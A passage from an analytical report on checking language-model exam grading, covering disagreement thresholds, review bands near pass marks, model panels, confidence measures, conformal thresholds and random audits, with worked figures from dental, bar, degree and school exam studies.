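A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of reviews but multiplies the missed errors by more than five. A school that judged the system by how few answers it flagged would prefer the pair in the last row, even though its two graders are nearly useless as a check on each other. Two current language models may be close to that row, since the correlations between models' errors were 0.90 to 0.93 in the UK study of degree assignments, though those figures are for marks rather than pass/fail decisions.

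The reviewer will also make mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong on 10% of the flagged answers, the total error rate is 2.8% when the two graders' errors are independent and 6.4% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both rates are lower than a single grader's 10%.

To tell where it falls in this table, a school needs a trustworthy score that comes from neither the grader nor the model. The flagging rate alone doesn't show whether two graders who agree are right.

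### Thresholds in large testing programmes

Testing companies used disagreement thresholds with scoring software long before language models. In the early 2010s, Educational Testing Service (ETS) had a person and a program called e-rater score each essay on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. If the scores were more than half a point apart on the six-point scale, a second person graded the essay. Otherwise the human score stood. On the TOEFL, ETS averaged the human and e-rater scores and accepted a gap of about 1.5 points on one of the essays. E-rater gave fractional scores, but if a model gives only whole marks, a half-point limit would flag every difference.

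Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who worked at ETS, set out the best-known conditions for using such a program in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012):

- Its QWK and its correlation with human scores should each be at least 0.70, at which point it accounts for about half the variation in the human scores.
- Its agreement with humans should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
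- Its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.
- Within any group of candidates, such as speakers of one language, that difference should be no more than 0.10.

These four conditions are a useful minimum, but none of them refers to a cut score, so a model can meet them all and still be unsafe for pass/fail decisions. In the dental study by Hassanein and colleagues, DeepSeek-3 had an ICC of 0.87 with the experts, who had an ICC of 0.84 with one another. Its average score was about 0.05 standard deviations above theirs. It therefore met the first three conditions, if an ICC can stand in for QWK, and the study did not test the fourth. Yet DeepSeek-3 misclassified a third of the answers near the pass mark.

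In its May 2026 report, NCBE describes two independent human graders as the default for every written answer on the American bar exam, with people settling any score gap beyond a preset tolerance. According to a 2025 article in The Bar Examiner, NCBE was researching whether models could give "secondary support" to human graders. NCBE's chair wrote in the same publication that it was also looking at how other testing organisations use AI in scoring, and that AI should support human expertise and not replace it.

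### Grading only some answers twice

The 2025 article also says that NCBE was exploring proportional double grading, in which two people grade the answers to some questions and one person grades the rest. This would reduce the workload without AI.

Grading questions once where graders rarely disagree would have saved little work in the January 2026 beta test. Graders rarely disagreed on the drafting sets, where only 3.2% of answers had scores outside the tolerance. By NCBE's counts, these sets made up just 10% of the double-graded answers, so grading them once would have cut the total number of first and second readings by only 5%. Counselling sets made up 71%, and 22% of those answers had scores outside the tolerance. Grading half of the counselling answers once would have saved 18% of the readings but left about 2,550 score differences outside the tolerance undetected.

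An exam body could instead pick a share of the answers to every question. The January 2024 field test came close to this, with 44% of about 37,000 answers double-graded. Light and Shoemaker say that double grading all of them was not feasible at that stage. About 30% of the double-graded answers needed adjudication. If disagreement would have been as common among the rest, a second grader would have disputed the scores of about 6,200 of them. No candidate's licence depended on the field test, but in a real exam some of those answers could have decided a result.

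A model could also score the answers that only one person grades, and a second person would then read only those flagged because the two scores disagree. Whether this would work as well as having a second person grade every answer depends on how often the model misses the same things as the first grader.

### The model as a second check

OpRaise, the project behind the UK study of degree assignments, recommends in its report that people decide all final marks, according to 张 (2026) in *AI与人*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. A model would be at most a "second pair of eyes" that looks for errors and inconsistencies or flags work on which the human and the model differ a lot.

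This cautious advice limits the harm a poor model can do. A wrong score from the model can waste a reviewer's time, but it can't change a mark unless a person agrees. Universities that mark each assignment once would gain a check but spend more time on marking.

The threshold needs to be set carefully because these models often disagree with good markers. In the study, they matched the official degree class on only 35% to 65% of assignments, so flagging every difference in class would send about half the work back for human review.

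A fixed gap in marks has another problem. The models compress marks towards the middle and put Firsts about 12 points too low, so a 10-point threshold would flag a typical First whether or not the human had made a mistake. It would be better to compare the model's mark with the one it usually gives to work of that standard. Going by the study's results, this is roughly 43 plus 0.28 times the human mark. Here are two invented assignments:

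| Human mark | Model's usual mark for such work | Model's mark this time | Gap from human | Gap from usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 64 | 64 | 11 | 0 |
| 62 | 60 | 53 | 9 | 7 |

A 10-point threshold flags the 75, where the model marked as it normally does, and misses the 62, where the model's mark was unusually low. A threshold of 5 points from the model's usual mark would flag the 62 and not the 75. The 75 could still be wrong, but the model's mark is no evidence against it.

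The best evidence that such gaps can expose human mistakes comes from hospital diagnosis rather than student work. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, used 300 cases from a South African hospital study. Language models diagnosed the patients, and three of those models also graded how well the diagnoses matched what the ward doctors had written. Panels of two specialists then reviewed the cases, about half of which the researchers had picked because the match was poor. The specialists disagreed with the ward doctors on 137 cases, and did so more often when the match was worse.

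The model graders in that study were also consistently harsher than the specialists. To correct this, Rouillard and colleagues used 330 specialist-scored diagnoses to fit a curve that converts the models' scores to the specialists' scale without changing their order. An exam body should make a similar correction before it sets a threshold. Otherwise, if a model always scores 2 points too low, a rule that flags 1-point disagreements will send nearly every answer to human review.

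### The dental school's proposal

Hassanein and colleagues want to save more time by letting the model score first. They suggest the following steps for dental schools:

1. The school tries the model on low-stakes coursework, where it can build trust and fix technical problems.
2. The model then gives the first scores in summative exams. Faculty review answers on which the model and a human differ by more than 1 point, answers with borderline grades, and a random sample.
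3. As a safeguard against lenient scoring, faculty also review "all low-score responses that the AI leniently marks".

They estimate that this would cut faculty grading time by 50–70%, or 50–60% elsewhere in the paper, but they did not time anyone. The cautious start is sensible, but the rule in the second step is circular. Faculty are supposed to read only the answers where the model's score differs from a human's by more than 1 point, but they can't know which answers those are until a human has scored them all.

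The rule does work if one person scores every answer and a second person reads those with a large gap. In the study, 38% of DeepSeek-3's scores and 56% of ChatGPT-4's were more than 1 point from the experts' consensus. Each answer would therefore need 1.38 or 1.56 human readings on average. Whether this saves anything depends on how many people grade each answer now:

| Graders per answer now | Change in readings with DeepSeek-3 | Change with ChatGPT-4 |
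|---|---|---|
| 3 | −54% | −48% |
| 2 | −31% | −22% |
| 1 | +38% | +56% |

The 50–60% estimate is about right for DeepSeek-3 if the school normally has three people grade everything, as the study did. Few schools can afford that for an ordinary exam. The paper describes double marking as the normal need, and with double marking the saving would be under a third. It would probably be smaller still in practice, because a single expert's score varies more than the consensus of three and would differ from the model's more often.

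The other triggers in the proposal need no human score. In the paper's classification table, DeepSeek-3 placed 38% of the answers in the borderline category. (The share with a large gap is also 38%, by coincidence.) If faculty read all the borderline answers and a random tenth of the rest, they would read 44% of the answers and save 56% of the time compared with single marking. That saving is within the paper's range. But the paper also suggests that faculty audit 10–20% of answers, and the borderline category alone is nearly twice the upper figure.

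With this cheaper version, faculty would miss most errors of two kinds. DeepSeek-3 scored at least a tenth of the truly borderline answers as incorrect, and faculty would not normally read those, so some students could fail because of a score no human had checked. To prevent this, faculty would also have to read every answer with a low score. They would then read about 70% of the answers, and the reduction in reading would fall to about 30% before any random sample was added.

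The other unseen errors are false passes, which the safeguard in the third step is meant to catch. But an over-scored answer may no longer have a low score. The experts considered 30% of the answers incorrect, and DeepSeek-3 placed 18.5% of those in a higher category. Faculty who search for leniently marked answers among the model's low scores will find none of these.

Reading the borderline category would catch most of them, because 14.8% of the incorrect answers were placed there and 3.7% were rated "ideal". Reviewers could find the "ideal" ones only through the random sample, and a 10% sample would include about one in ten. ChatGPT-4 rated 7.4% of the incorrect answers "ideal".

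These small percentages are very uncertain because the study's results may be based on only about 90 answers. If so, the 26 incorrect answers that DeepSeek-3 put in the top category may represent a single answer.

### Triggers for a model that scores first

No More Marking's *Double Marker*, a service for English schools, avoids the circularity by having people mark a small sample. It covers practice exams taken by pupils of about 16, not professional exams. A model ranks the pupils' scripts by comparing them with one another. Each teacher marks six or seven scripts without seeing the model's results, and software uses those marks to convert the ranking into exam marks. If a teacher's mark is far from the model's, the platform flags the script, and a senior marker can overrule the model.

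Fourteen schools took part in a pilot in June and July 2026, and a round for 50 schools was due that autumn. The sample can show that the model marks too harshly overall, and the conversion corrects for this, but the gap rule protects only the pupils whose scripts a teacher marked. That is reasonable for a practice exam, but in a licensing exam it would leave most candidates with no human check on their own answers.

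Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, propose checking the model's own scores for inconsistencies. After the model has graded a question, a second prompt compares the answers in small random groups. It flags answers with similar reasoning but different marks, scores that don't fit the rubric, and scores given with low confidence. The process repeats with new groups, and an instructor receives a list of the flagged cases, with the most serious first.

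A review list of matching proofs that received different scores could help a human catch a careless slip, such as the model giving 2 points to one proof and 5 to the other, but not a mistake the model makes consistently, because both proofs would get the same wrong score. The study tested only the model's scores, on about 28 students' exams, and not the review list.

One of its results suggests that producing few gaps is a poor reason to choose a system. A more generous prompt reduced the average error of Gemini 3.1 Pro's total scores from 12.7 points to 8.0, so a fixed threshold would probably have flagged fewer students. But the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, which means the model had become worse at telling strong students from weak ones.

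### Why a 1-point threshold is within the noise

Any threshold should be larger than the differences that ordinary grading error produces. The standard error of measurement (SEM) follows from the standard deviation (SD) and the reliability of the scores:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

In the dental study, the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If we treat DeepSeek-3's agreement with the experts (0.87) as the reliability, the standard error of measurement is 3.9 × √0.13 = 1.4 points, so a 1-point threshold is smaller than the typical error in one score.

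The gap between two scores is even noisier because it contains the errors of both. Its standard deviation is 1.4 × √2 = 2.0. With bell-shaped errors and whole-number scores, two equally good graders would differ by more than 1 point on about 45% of answers, even when both grade as usual. The rule would send many of these answers to a reviewer.

Noise alone would exceed a threshold of about 4 points only 5% of the time. This threshold would require much less human review, since only 7.5% of DeepSeek-3's scores were more than 3 points out. But the best threshold depends on where the score lies. Four points would be far too loose near the pass mark, where an answer worth 4 could get a 7 and pass without review. At the top of the scale, the same 3-point error might change a 12 to a 9, which is still a pass.

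### A review band around the cut score

A review band is a range of scores around the cut score within which a human reads every submission. Its width depends on the size of the model's errors and how much risk the school will accept. Suppose the school wants at most a 5% chance that model error has put a score just outside the band on the wrong side of the cut score. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the band should extend 1.645 times their standard deviation on each side of the cut score.

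The dental study's pass mark lies between 5 and 6, so the band is centred on 5.5. The model's typical error is 1.4 points if the experts' scores are about as noisy as the model's. If the school treats the experts' consensus as correct, all of the disagreement counts as the model's error, and the typical error rises to about 1.9 points.

| Typical error of the model | Half-width of the band | Scores that a human reads | Share of answers, if evenly spread |
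|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.3 | 4 to 7 | 31% |
| 1.9 | 3.1 | 3 to 8 | 46% |

An even spread is a fair approximation here because its standard deviation would be 3.7, close to the 3.6 of DeepSeek-3's scores. A school using the wider band would read roughly half as much as it would with single marking.

The calculation also assumes that the model is as likely to score too high as too low. DeepSeek-3 was about 1.5 points more lenient on incorrect answers than on borderline ones, so the band should extend further above the cut score than below it. Adding 1.5 points to the upper edge of the narrower band would take it from 7 to 9, and humans would then read 46% of the answers.

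No reasonable band catches the largest errors. When DeepSeek-3's score was off by more than 3 points, it was off by about 6 on average. An answer worth 3 could therefore get a 9, which falls outside both bands in the table. Review bands handle ordinary noise well, but a school needs another check for gross mistakes.

The bands above apply to single answers, but students usually pass or fail on a total. Across nine answers, independent errors partly cancel out, and the typical error in the total is 1.4 × √9 = 4.2 points out of 108. The band extends about 7 points on each side, which is 6% of the available marks, compared with 19% for a single answer. It makes sense to apply the band to totals and have a human regrade all the answers of any student whose total falls inside it.

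The band can be narrower only if the model's errors on different answers are independent. If the model overrates one student's fluent style on all nine answers, the errors add up and the band has to go back to 19% of the marks. A school can check for this by having experts regrade complete exams for a sample of students, not just scattered answers.

On the bar exam, such a band can include a large share of examinees. NCBE gives a total SEM of 11.5 points for the beta test, on a scale from 500 to 750, and recommends a pass mark between 610 and 620. The pass rate was 61.0% at 610 and 47.5% at 620, so more than one in eight examinees scored within that ten-point range. A band of one SEM on each side of 615 would include about 30% of examinees, and a band of 1.645 SEMs on each side would include over 40%.

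Regrading would not resolve all of those cases, because much of a candidate's measurement error comes from which questions happened to be on the exam, and 49% of the score comes from multiple choice, which a machine marks against a key. To decide whom to regrade, an exam body should therefore use a narrower band, calculated from grading error alone.

### Panels of models

When several models score the same work, their scores can be compared before any human has read it. This gets around the circularity in the dental proposal. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, used a panel to grade final oral exams in an undergraduate course on managing AI products at New York University. A voice program questioned 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 then graded each transcript on five criteria worth up to 4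 points each:

1. Each model scored the transcript independently and quoted passages to support its scores.
2. Each received the other two models' scores, reasons and quotations, without their names, and could revise its own.
3. Claude combined everything into a final score out of 20 and wrote the feedback.

In one exam, a student presented a tool for finding risks in contracts. One model lowered its score for how the student framed the problem after receiving another model's comment that the student had never worked through the tool's indirect effects.

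Deliberation raised the share of criterion scores on which all three models agreed exactly from 29% to 74% in the autumn and from 49% to 86% in the spring. Gemini was the most lenient. In the autumn, its total out of 20 was 3.3 points above Claude's before deliberation and 1.1 points above afterward.

A person audits an exam if, after deliberation, Claude's and GPT-5's scores differ by more than 1 point out of 20, or Gemini's score is more than 2 points from the midpoint between them. In the spring, this rule flagged one exam out of 37, and grading cost less than a dollar per exam.

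The low audit rate is less reassuring than it seems. Before deliberation in the autumn, Claude and GPT-5 were within 1 point of each other for only 64% of students, so the same 1-point rule would have flagged 36% of exams. Deliberation may have corrected many of those scores, but it may also have led one model to adopt another's mistake. Ipeirotis and Rizakos can't rule this out, though they consider it less likely because the models cited evidence when they changed their scores. But a model can also find a quotation to support a bad score. It would be safer to base the audit rule on the gaps before deliberation, when the scores are still independent.

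The comparison with human grades was too informal to show whether the panel moved in the right direction. The instructor and a teaching assistant graded all the autumn exams, and the instructor's grades were closest to those of Gemini, the lenient model that had lowered its scores most. After reading the other models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their stricter scores. The instructor may have been too generous at first because they knew the course covered some topics thinly. But the instructor changed the grades after reading the models' arguments, so the revised grades are not an independent check on the models. If the instructor's first grades were right, the panel agreed on scores that were too low, and the audit rule would not have flagged them.

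The hospital study gives a rare count of the serious errors that a panel makes together. The specialists had rated about 95 of the diagnoses as dangerous to the patient. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error whenever a model rated one of these at least 3 points safer on a 5-point scale. At least one of the three models made such an error on eight diagnoses, and a majority did so on five. The average of their scores was still severely wrong on four, so averaging did no better than the best single model, which made three severe errors. (Human panels who rescored a small sample had a higher rate, 16.7% compared with 4.2% for the average of the models.)

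Some of these gaps had causes other than model error. In one case, the specialists marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. In another, the specialists had the patient's age and the models did not. A reviewer of a flagged exam answer should likewise consider that the human score may be wrong, or that one grader may have had information the other lacked.

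Using disagreement to trigger review was more useful than averaging scores to correct errors. The published error rates imply that all three models made a severe error on two of the eight diagnoses, while at least one model avoided it on the other six. A rule that called in a doctor whenever one model flagged a danger and another did not could have caught those six, but would have missed the two that every model got wrong.

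## Model confidence and random audits

A disagreement threshold needs at least two scores to compare. When a single model has graded the whole exam, a school can instead look for errors by reviewing the grades in which the model has the least confidence, or by having experts regrade a random sample. Low confidence can point to particular grades that may be wrong, while a random sample lets the school estimate how common errors are overall. Most of the research on confidence uses school science questions and university coursework, not professional exams.

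### Three measures of confidence

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three measures on yes/no grading decisions, such as whether an answer satisfies one item in a rubric:

- **Self-reported confidence.** The prompt asks the model for a number along with its grade. In this study the number ran from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted it to a scale from 0 to 1.
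- **Token probability.** This is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text, or token, containing its grade. If it outputs "yes" and the variants of "yes" had a total probability of 0.93, its confidence is 0.93. Some commercial services don't disclose these probabilities.
- **Self-consistency.** The model grades the same answer several times, and its confidence is the share of runs that gave the most common grade. If four runs out of five say "yes", the confidence is 0.8. Five runs also cost five times as much as one.

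None of these numbers is necessarily the probability that the grade is right. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) write in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* that token probability can be especially misleading. By the time a model generates the final "yes" or "no", the decision is already made, so the probability mostly reflects how predictable the wording is.

To check a confidence measure, researchers sort the grades into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its grades that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

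ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model grades 100 answers. It reports a confidence of 0.9 on 80 of them and grades 64 of those correctly, which is 80%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. It reports 0.6 on the other 20 and grades 12 correctly, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

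A school will care more about coverage at a fixed risk, which is the largest share of answers the model can grade while keeping its error rate on them below a chosen limit. A stricter limit means that people must grade more of the answers.

### How much a school could automate

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on three sets of student answers. SciEntsBank and Beetle contain short answers about science and electronics, and RiceChem contains long chemistry answers. The four larger models were right on roughly 72% to 78% of decisions, depending on the answers and the method. This table shows how many answers they could grade alone, on average, with an error rate of at most 10%:

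| Confidence measure | SciEntsBank | Beetle | RiceChem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 31.0% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Token probability | 19.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Self-consistency | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Even with the best measure, people would have to grade 69% of the SciEntsBank answers and 96% of the chemistry answers. The three smaller models could grade less than 10% of any set alone. With a limit of 5%, the largest share any model could grade alone was 19.5%, by Llama 3.3 70B on SciEntsBank.

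Self-consistency did so badly because the models' grades rarely varied between runs. Across all models and datasets, the five runs gave the same grade on 89.5% of answers, and no threshold can be stricter than a unanimous vote. Even if every split-vote grade had been wrong, roughly 13% to 19% of the unanimous grades would have been wrong too, which is still over the limit.

The other two measures also bunched at the top of the scale, with 86% of values above 0.8. A teacher who chose 0.8 as a cautious threshold would let nearly everything through, including a large share of the errors. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise setting the threshold based on the values a particular model produces.

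These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A model that was right 90% of the time would meet the 10% limit without any confidence measure. For stronger models, a confidence measure would be useful if it could locate the remaining errors.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Confidence is useful for choosing which grades to review only if it is higher on right grades than on wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The best-calibrated model in the grading study, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average AUC of 0.668. It could grade about 20% of the SciEntsBank answers alone within the 10% limit, less than the average for the large models.

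Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a starker example in general question answering. They compared eight confidence measures on 10,705 answers from a small Google model. The model's self-reported confidence had one of the lowest ECEs, 0.07, but it took only eight different values and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A threshold of 0.5 would have accepted almost every answer and raised accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.82. Their own measure, a small classifier trained on the model's internal state, had a much worse ECE of 0.22 but an AUC of nearly 0.88.

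A school can correct poor calibration with local data. If only 70% of the grades with a stated confidence of 0.9 turn out to be right, it can treat 0.9 as 0.7 from then on. This doesn't help if the confidence measure ranks answers poorly, because their order stays the same. A school choosing between confidence measures should therefore first compare how many answers each would let it safely grade automatically, and consider calibration error afterwards.

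### Adding information from human scores

Cong and colleagues got better results by combining the model's confidence with a measure of how ambiguous each answer was. They used 4,562 SciEntsBank answers and one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, and worked as follows:

1. They set aside 10% of the answers, about 456, with their human scores.
2. They sorted these answers into groups with similar meanings and measured how mixed the human scores were in each group. If p is the share of correct answers in a group, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 if all the answers got the same score, 0.47 if 90% were correct, and 1 if half were.
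3. They gave each new answer the entropy of the group it most resembled.
4. They trained a classifier on the human scores to combine this entropy with the three confidence measures and the length of the answer.

The model alone was right on 70.4% of the answers. When the researchers reserved the 40% with the lowest combined confidence for human graders, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%.

Of every 100 answers, the model grades about 30 wrongly. Six of these errors are among the 60 answers it keeps, and about 24 are among the 40 that go to people. If people graded those 40 perfectly, six errors would remain, compared with about 18 if the 40 had been chosen at random.

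The model was therefore wrong on roughly 59% of the answers that went to people. On a yes/no decision, reversing all of those grades would have made them more accurate overall. This suggests that the classifier had learned something about the right answers from the human scores, as well as detecting the model's uncertainty. That is useful to a school that can afford to grade 10% of its answers by hand, but it makes the result a poor guide to how well the model's confidence would work without human scores.

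The two grading studies differ on which measure had the lowest calibration error. It was self-reported confidence in the work by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, but self-consistency, at 0.029, in the work by Cong and colleagues. One likely reason is that Cong and colleagues first corrected every measure with the local human scores. Even after this correction, self-consistency was off by 0.279 in its worst range of values, compared with 0.100 for the combined measure. A low average error can hide a range in which the confidence is badly wrong, and that range could include most of the borderline answers.

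### When a strong model repeats its mistakes

*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) suggests that strong reasoning models such as GPT-5, which work through a problem at length before they answer, might make human oversight of grading unnecessary. The study covered 46 students on a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. Four people graded the answers to set the standard, though one graded only part of the work. GPT-5 and two weaker models then scored each answer seven times. To simulate human review, the researchers replaced a score with a human grader's if 70% or fewer of the runs agreed on it.

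The table shows how many students' course grades fell within the range of the human graders' results:

| Method | Students within the human range | Human grading time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 34 of 46 | 100% |
| GPT-5, most common of seven scores | 36 of 46 | 100% |
| GPT-5 with human review | 40 of 46 | 93% |
| Three models, most common score | 11 of 46 | 100% |
| Three models with human review | 44 of 46 | about 40% |

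GPT-5 graded well without any review. Of its 46 grades, 36 fell within the range of the human grades, and the rest were at most 0.6 points outside it on the Dutch ten-point scale. This is not quite human performance, because every human grader falls within that range by definition. An error of half a point could also cause someone near the pass mark to fail.

Human review helped GPT-5 less than it helped the three models together, because GPT-5 tended to repeat its scores whether or not they were right. The low number of flagged answers is therefore a poor measure of how many scores were wrong. Combining GPT-5 with weaker models exposed more of its errors, but only because people then regraded much more of the work. The simulation also makes human review look better than it is, because the replacement scores came from the same people who had set the standard.

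The UK degree assignments are a good reason not to generalise from the programming course. When the models that Corsi and colleagues tested marked the same work again, they gave almost exactly the same marks, even where those marks matched the official ones poorly. Checking for self-consistency would therefore have flagged very little of that work.

The rubrics for the two kinds of work differ in how much they leave to the grader's judgment. The Amsterdam rubrics listed specific deductions, and the researchers had reworded some of them after earlier tests. One rubric had required students to "explicitly" mention division by zero, and an earlier model marked down students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0. After the rewording, the share of wrong scores on that question fell from 45% to 14%, although the models and prompts had also changed. A clinical short answer with a detailed checklist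 is probably closer to the Amsterdam questions, while a legal essay is closer to the UK assignments. For the essay, a school shouldn't rely on a model's consistency at all.

### Setting a threshold on local data

A threshold that works on one exam may fail on the next. The Amsterdam researchers chose 0.7 after testing many settings on the first assignment. On the four later assignments, that threshold was too low for each of the three original models when it was used alone, and many wrong scores went unflagged.

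A safer way is to have experts grade a random sample of answers from the exam itself, without seeing the model's scores. The school then starts with the model's most confident grades and works down until there are too many errors. Here is an invented sample of 200 answers, with self-reported confidence from 1 to 10:

| Confidence needed to skip review | Automated | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper 95% limit |
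|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 8% |
| 9 or more | 140 | 10 | 7.1% | 12% |
| 8 or more | 180 | 20 | 11.1% | 16% |
| Any | 200 | 29 | 14.5% | 19% |

If the school accepts 10% errors, only a confidence threshold of 10 keeps the upper limit for the error rate below 10%, and it automates 30% of the answers. A threshold of 9 would automate 70%. Its observed error rate is acceptable, but the sample is small, and the true rate could easily be 12%. A larger sample would narrow the gap between the observed rate and the upper limit, and might justify a threshold of 9.

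For a licensing exam, the school should also count false passes separately, because the ten errors in the second row could all be harmless one-point errors on strong answers or all be passes given to answers that should have failed.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods use a sample with known scores to set a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Alves and Vermeersch describe two such methods for controlling the error rate but use neither to set their own thresholds.

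One method is to choose the threshold through a series of statistical tests. In the example, the school starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it as long as the upper limit on the error rate stays below 10%. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed, which is 10. If the sample is random, this procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is above 10%.

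The other method extends conformal prediction and controls an average. If e is the number of errors among the automated grades and n is the size of the whole sample, the school picks the loosest threshold for which

(e + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

This gives 11/201 = 5.5% for a confidence of 9 or more, which is acceptable, and 21/201 = 10.4% for 8 or more, which is slightly too high. The school can therefore automate 70% of the answers, more than twice as many as with the tests.

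The difference arises because the average method gives a weaker guarantee. It limits automated errors as a share of all answers, including those that people grade. If a school automated only 30% of its answers, a limit of 10% of the total would allow a third of the automated grades to be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average across possible samples, so a school with an unlucky sample could exceed the limit. An exam body that advertises a "guaranteed 10% error rate" should say which kind of guarantee it means.

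Neither method guarantees anything about a particular student or group of students. Suppose 15% of the automated answers lie near the pass mark and the model gets 40% of those wrong. If it gets just under 5% of the others wrong, the overall error rate is 10%. That still meets the guarantee, even though the model is too unreliable to depend on near the pass mark, where the decisions are hardest.

The guarantee also depends on the sample resembling the answers that the model will grade. A sample from last year's exam does not qualify if the questions have changed. Also, 200 answers from 20 students contain less independent information than 200 answers from 200 students. The method treats the experts' scores as correct, so it would not count errors where the experts missed the same faults as the model. I would therefore treat the threshold as a starting point that regular audits have to confirm.

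### What a random audit can show

The Ain Shams dental exam produced 2,358 answers, so a 10% random sample would contain 236. Suppose experts regrade the sample and find no serious errors, which might mean scores more than 3 points out. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean sample of n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible:

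upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 236 answers, the limit is about 1.3%. The school can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that, but this would still allow for about 28 serious errors in the exam. The audit protects individual students much less well, because each wrong answer has only a 10% chance of being in the sample:

| Serious errors in the exam | Chance that a 10% sample includes at least one |
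|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 28 | 95% |

An audit is therefore better suited to rejecting a poor system than to finding its last few mistakes. DeepSeek-3's grades were off by more than 3 points on 7.5% of the dental answers. An audit of 236 answers would contain about 18 such errors, so a school would notice the problem long before finishing the audit.

These figures assume that the experts recognise every serious error they read. If they miss one in five, a clean sample of 236 is equivalent to only about 189 perfect readings, and the upper limit rises to 1.6%.

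A school also has to choose between auditing answers and auditing students. The 262 dental students each wrote nine answers, and experts can't tell from scattered answers whether a student's overall result was right. If they instead regrade all nine answers for 26 students, they read about as many answers as before. But even if all 26 results are correct, as many as 27 of the 262 students (about 10%) could still have the wrong result. That upper limit is much weaker than the 1.3% for single answers.

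### Why a random sample must stay random

In Texas, an automated engine that is not a general language model like ChatGPT scores the written answers in the state's school exams, known as STAAR. According to the Texas Education Agency, at least 25% of the answers then go to human scorers, whose scores help the agency monitor the engine. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide for Texas schools, explains that the 25% includes answers on which the engine has low confidence, and others that are blank, copied or possibly off topic. The 25% is therefore not a purely random sample.

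Sending low-confidence answers to people is sensible, but a sample full of hard cases can't be used to measure how well the engine scores the rest. The Texas Education Agency appears to have evaluated the low-confidence answers separately from a random sample. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine met the agency's standards for every question on the full random sample but did poorly on the low-confidence answers. This is the pattern to hope for, since flagging answers is useful only if the flagged ones are harder to score.

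Complaints are an even less representative sample. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that Texas received 64,489 requests to rescore written answers in its reading exams in spring 2026, and that human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given 58% of the scores that went up and humans 42%, though humans had scored only about a quarter of the answers. Humans received the hardest answers, and school districts chose which scores to challenge, so these figures don't show that humans were worse graders.

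A rescore also doesn't show which score was right. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* quotes an opinion that rejected Dallas's argument because a rescore shows only whether the machine and the second grader agree. In an audit, a single expert's disagreement with the model should likewise count as a possible error, and a second expert should check it before anyone adds it to the error total.

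### Why small groups need their own samples

A random sample of the whole exam contains very few answers from small groups of students. Here is what a clean 10% sample of the dental exam would show about groups of different sizes:

| Group | Answers | Answers in the sample | Upper limit if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,358 | 236 | 1.3% |
| 20% of students | 472 | 47 | 6.2% |
| 5% of students | 118 | 12 | 22% |
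| 1% of students | 24 | 2 | 78% |

If a group makes up 5% of students, the model could be wrong on a fifth of that group's answers and the audit might well find no errors. Some errors do fall mainly on one group. Jadhav and colleagues, for example, found penalties for non-native phrasing.

The school should therefore draw a separate sample from each group it is concerned about. To keep the upper limit on a group's error rate to 5%, experts would have to read 59 of its answers and find no errors. That is half the answers from a group that wrote 5% of the exam's answers (118), and more than twice as many as a group that wrote 1% would have. For groups that small, the school can have experts read every answer, or it can combine several exams if the model and the type of question have stayed the same. When the school calculates the error rate for the whole exam, it must give less weight to each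 answer from the groups it sampled more heavily.

Confidence thresholds also need to be checked across different kinds of answers. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that features of the student's answer often changed how well confidence predicted accuracy. A threshold that works well on average could still let through far more errors for students who write unusually. The Amsterdam researchers did not test for this and name it as a question for future work.

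### The Massachusetts scoring failure

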